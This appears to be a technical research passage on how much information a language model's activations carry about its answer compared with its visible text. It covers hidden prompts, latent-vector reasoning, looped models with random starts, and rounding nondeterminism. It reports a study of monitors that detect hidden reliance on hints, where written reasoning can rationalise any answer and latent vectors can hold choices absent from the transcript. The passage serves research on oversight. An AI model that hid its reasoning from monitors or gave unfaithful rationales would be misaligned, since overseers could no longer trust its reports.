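Someone who knows a model's weights may still not see all of its input. The bound compares the activations with the full prefix, but people often see only part of that prefix, and some models also use vectors or random numbers that never appear as tokens.

### Hidden prompts and summarised reasoning

Commercial providers often keep their system prompts private, and some show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. As with unknown weights, a reader who can't see this text can learn something new about the answer from the activations, but no more than they would learn from the hidden text itself.

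Suppose a shop's chatbot always recommends the brand named in its secret prompt, which is equally likely to be brand A or brand B. The activations then carry 1 bit of information about its recommendation that the visible conversation lacks. The full prefix includes the secret prompt, so it carries that bit too. The theorem therefore holds, but it applies to a longer text than the customer can see.

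A summary can lose information in the same way. In the worked example with two possible opening sentences, the opening carries 0.531 bits about the answer. A summary that only mentions "comparing the options" carries none, and one that reports the right opening nine times out of ten carries 0.32 bits. A summary of the reasoning up to the cut can't carry more information about the answer than that reasoning does. But if the provider writes the summary after the model has finished, even its first line may reveal the answer.

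Whoever has the activations usually has the hidden text too, because computing the activations requires it. A probe therefore gives the provider no Shannon information about the answer beyond what its logs and weights contain. Publishing the activations might reveal the hidden prompt, since Nikolaou and colleagues' inversion method recovered short prompts exactly from a small model's activations.

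### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models replace most or all of the written reasoning with a short series of vectors. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, describe one such design:

1. The model processes the question and a marker that opens the reasoning.
2. A small two-layer network transforms the last layer's vector at the final position.
3. The result becomes the next input, in the place where a token's starting vector would normally go.
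4. After six of these vectors, a second marker ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model during training, a decoder that has to reconstruct each written step of a worked solution from the corresponding vector. It removes the decoder after training, so the main model still writes no reasoning.

Write Q for the question and F for one pass through the model. The vectors are then

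z₁ = F(Q), z₂ = F(Q, z₁), …, z₆ = F(Q, z₁, …, z₅)

Substituting the first equation into the second makes z₂ a function of Q alone, and the same holds for the remaining vectors. This loop involves no sampling, unlike written reasoning, which can depend on the sampler's draws. Shen and colleagues therefore call CODI deterministic and report a single run of it, but average ten runs of the model that writes its reasoning. The bound applies to CODI with the question as the text. In a version based on Llama-3.2-1B, the six vectors contain 12,288 numbers, but they add no Shannon information about the answer beyond what the question provides.

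The vectors can still make information more usable. Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 version solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 19.1% for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. A probe may also improve from the first vector to the sixth while the text stays the same, which can only mean that the information has become more usable.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, a small CODI model received three numbers. It had to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. With 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16. The model never wrote the intermediate result, but the researchers could read it from all six vectors by applying the model's output layer to them. This method, called the logit lens, gave the correct value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71,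 depending on the vector. The intermediate result could also be calculated from the question. When the task had four or more steps, the researchers could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results.

The vectors can also lose information from the question. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of vectors from four to five in Coconut, an earlier design of this kind, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In the failed models, the vectors had become nearly identical. They mostly encoded numbers and had lost almost all information about which operations to perform.

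### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether such models are harder to monitor than models that write out their reasoning. They added a hint to each question, a remark in which the user suggests the correct answer. The target was whether the model relied on the hint, meaning that it gave that answer with the hint but a different one without it. They avoided wrong hints because a model seldom arrives at the same wrong answer by itself, so its answer alone would nearly always reveal whether it had relied on the hint.

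The researchers compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. One version answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT. At first, the CODI and SIM-CoT models did worse on GSM8K when the prompt contained the right answer. The researchers therefore trained every version to use hints, so the behaviour they later detected was partly artificial.

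The first monitor was a language model fine-tuned to predict reliance on the hint from the hinted question and the visible output. The second had the same training but also received the top ten logit-lens words for each reasoning vector. The third was a probe on the activations at the answer tokens. The table shows each monitor's average AUROC. The paper only plots these averages, so the values come from its scores on other datasets and the changes it reports, and may be off by 0.01.

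| Task and model | Text | Text and vectors as words | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 0.92 | – | 0.91 |
| GSM8K, CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K, SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ECQA, no reasoning | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| ECQA, written reasoning | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| ECQA, CODI | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ECQA, SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

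On GSM8K, the text monitor did as well as the probe when the model wrote out its reasoning, because relying on a hint often left a visible contradiction. For example, one response's last calculation gave 80, but its final answer was 60. The final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On ECQA, where a mismatch meant that the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, the rates were 26% and 7%. The written reasoning helped the monitor much less on ECQA because a model can make up a plausible reason for almost any answer to an everyday question.

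Turning the vectors into words brought the score close to the probe's on GSM8K but didn't help on ECQA. SIM-CoT's own decoder did worse than the logit lens on GSM8K (0.83) and only slightly better on ECQA (0.80). For an ECQA question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the decoder translated all six vectors into variations on people having a vacation in a house.

The probe's lead on ECQA is in usable information. As in Denamganaï's hint experiment, someone with the weights could rerun each question without the hint. Because the models ran at temperature zero, this would score 1.0 from the text alone, apart from rounding effects. The text monitors didn't have the weights, and for most of the models on ECQA, access to the activations partly made up for that.

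The probe's advantage didn't always carry over to new data. When Ferreira and colleagues applied the ECQA probes to SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the score for SIM-CoT fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The mathematics probes' scores fell by at most 0.05 on a second set of word problems.

### Loops and random starts

The Ouro model that Kirin studied is a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The extra loops give a probe more activations, but these depend only on the tokens and weights, so the bound still applies. In a separate task, Kirin used probes on layer 8 to pick the best of several finished answers. With the same text on every loop, the probes succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance.

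Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, is different because it starts from noise. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe how it predicts a token:

1. Two ordinary layers turn the tokens into vectors, e.
2. The program draws a random starting state, s₀.
3. A block of four layers computes s₁ from e and s₀, then s₂ from e and s₁, and so on, typically for 32 rounds.
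4. Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

If N stands for all the random numbers drawn so far, the activations are H = f(S, N). The text alone no longer determines them, so its bound can fail. Suppose half of the possible starting states lead to answer A and half to B. Before the model writes anything, the text carries no information about the answer, but the activations can carry a full bit. The data-processing inequality still holds for the text and N together, so someone who had recorded N could recover that bit without the activations.

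The noise matters less if the computation removes its effect. Geiping and colleagues chose a random start to encourage the model to reach the same end state from any start. They plotted the model's internal states from up to five different starts, and the paths soon converged on the same point or the same repeating orbit. These plots don't show how often a different start changes the next token.

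*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) disturbed Huginn's state partway through with noise a tenth the size of the state. On average, each further round shrank the disturbance to 89.2% of its previous size, a rate that would leave less than 3% after 32 rounds. The real starting state is entirely random, so its effect could fade at a different rate.

Still, some of the noise reaches the output. *LoopCD* (2026) always took Huginn's most probable token and relied on the random starts alone to produce different candidate answers. Average accuracy on GSM8K was stable, at 33.0% over four random seeds with a 95% interval of about one point either way. Even so, individual answers could have changed, with some becoming right while others became wrong.

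Huginn normally draws a new random starting state for every token. The activations at the cut may therefore show which of two nearly tied tokens the model will write next, which no one could know from the text and weights alone. Once the model writes that token, the text shows which one it was. Noise from earlier starting states could also remain in the stored activations and affect later tokens, but the effect should be small if the states converge as the plots suggest.

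Noise can have a more lasting effect on models that reason in vectors, because the noisy vectors stay in the model's input while it writes the whole answer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two ways to add noise, either by adding random numbers to each vector or by randomly switching off parts of the network. *GTS* (2026) replaces the fixed noise with a small trained module that tailors the random changes to the context. All three methods aim to produce varied attempts at the same question, so the noise is meant to affect the answer. A model of this kind could make a choice that doesn't appear in the transcript and stick to it, which an ordinary transformer can't do.

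### Rounding differences

Ordinary models have no deliberate noise, but rounding makes their activations depend slightly on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines points out that the server is deterministic, because the same set of simultaneous requests always gives the same results. But a user can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how far this can change a model's answers. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. When a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on the AIME'24 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its response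 to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations were zero.

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each counts for more than three percentage points. On a set of 500 easier problems, the standard deviation in accuracy was 1.04 points. Long reasoning seems to increase the variation between runs, since it gives small differences more chances to change a token. Where two of the runs diverged, one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word and continued from a different prefix.

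The activations therefore depend on the set-up as well as the text. As with a hidden prompt, they can add no more information about the answer than knowing the set-up would. If the reader knows that the run used one of Yuan and colleagues' twelve set-ups, the limit is log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits. A probe would probably get far less, because long before two runs diverge, their activations differ only by small rounding errors. The probe would have to predict from those errors which of two almost equally likely tokens the model will choose much later. Rounding matters more in practice to a text reader who reruns the model at temperature zero on different hardware, since the new run may end in a different answer.

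Engineers can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the model down. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, is 34.35% slower on average. This mode also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes sampled text reproducible at temperatures above zero. Someone who knew the weights, the prefix and the seed could then compute the final answer in advance. Neither the text nor the activations contain the seed, so this person would know more than an ideal reader who has only the prefix and the weights.

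### Where the cut falls

Text and activations can also differ because they end at different tokens. When the sampler adds a token to the text, the model doesn't process it until the next pass. If S(t) is the text up to token t and H(t) the activations over the same tokens, then just after the next draw

I(Y; H(t)) ≤ I(Y; S(t)) ≤ I(Y; S(t+1))

The bound holds, but the text includes each new token before the model has processed it, and that one token can carry a lot of information. If the two openings in the worked example differ in their first word, then as soon as the sampler draws that word, the text carries all 0.531 bits and the activations carry none. One more forward pass removes the difference. At the end of a response, the server may skip that pass because it has no further token to predict, so saved activations may be missing the last token.

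The opposite mismatch can make the bound appear to fail. If the reader stops at token 100 and the probe uses activations from token 110, the model may have stated its answer in the ten tokens the reader hasn't seen. Ferreira and colleagues' comparison avoids this mismatch because their text monitors also saw the answer, but it doesn't test whether a probe could have detected reliance on the hint earlier.

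Researchers can process a finished transcript once and keep only the activations up to each cut, instead of stopping the model there. The causal mask prevents later text from affecting these activations, so they match the ones the model computed while writing, apart from rounding. Searching for a phrase to choose the cut can put it in the wrong place. Kirin's original cut at the final-answer line sometimes removed the reasoning too, because the model often wrote an empty answer line before it began to reason.

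Some methods for speeding up generation also process text the reader never sees. Geiping and colleagues describe one for Huginn, where the model drafts several tokens using fewer rounds and then checks them using more. During the check, the activations cover the whole draft, including tokens the model may then reject. The bound applies if we count the draft as part of the prefix.
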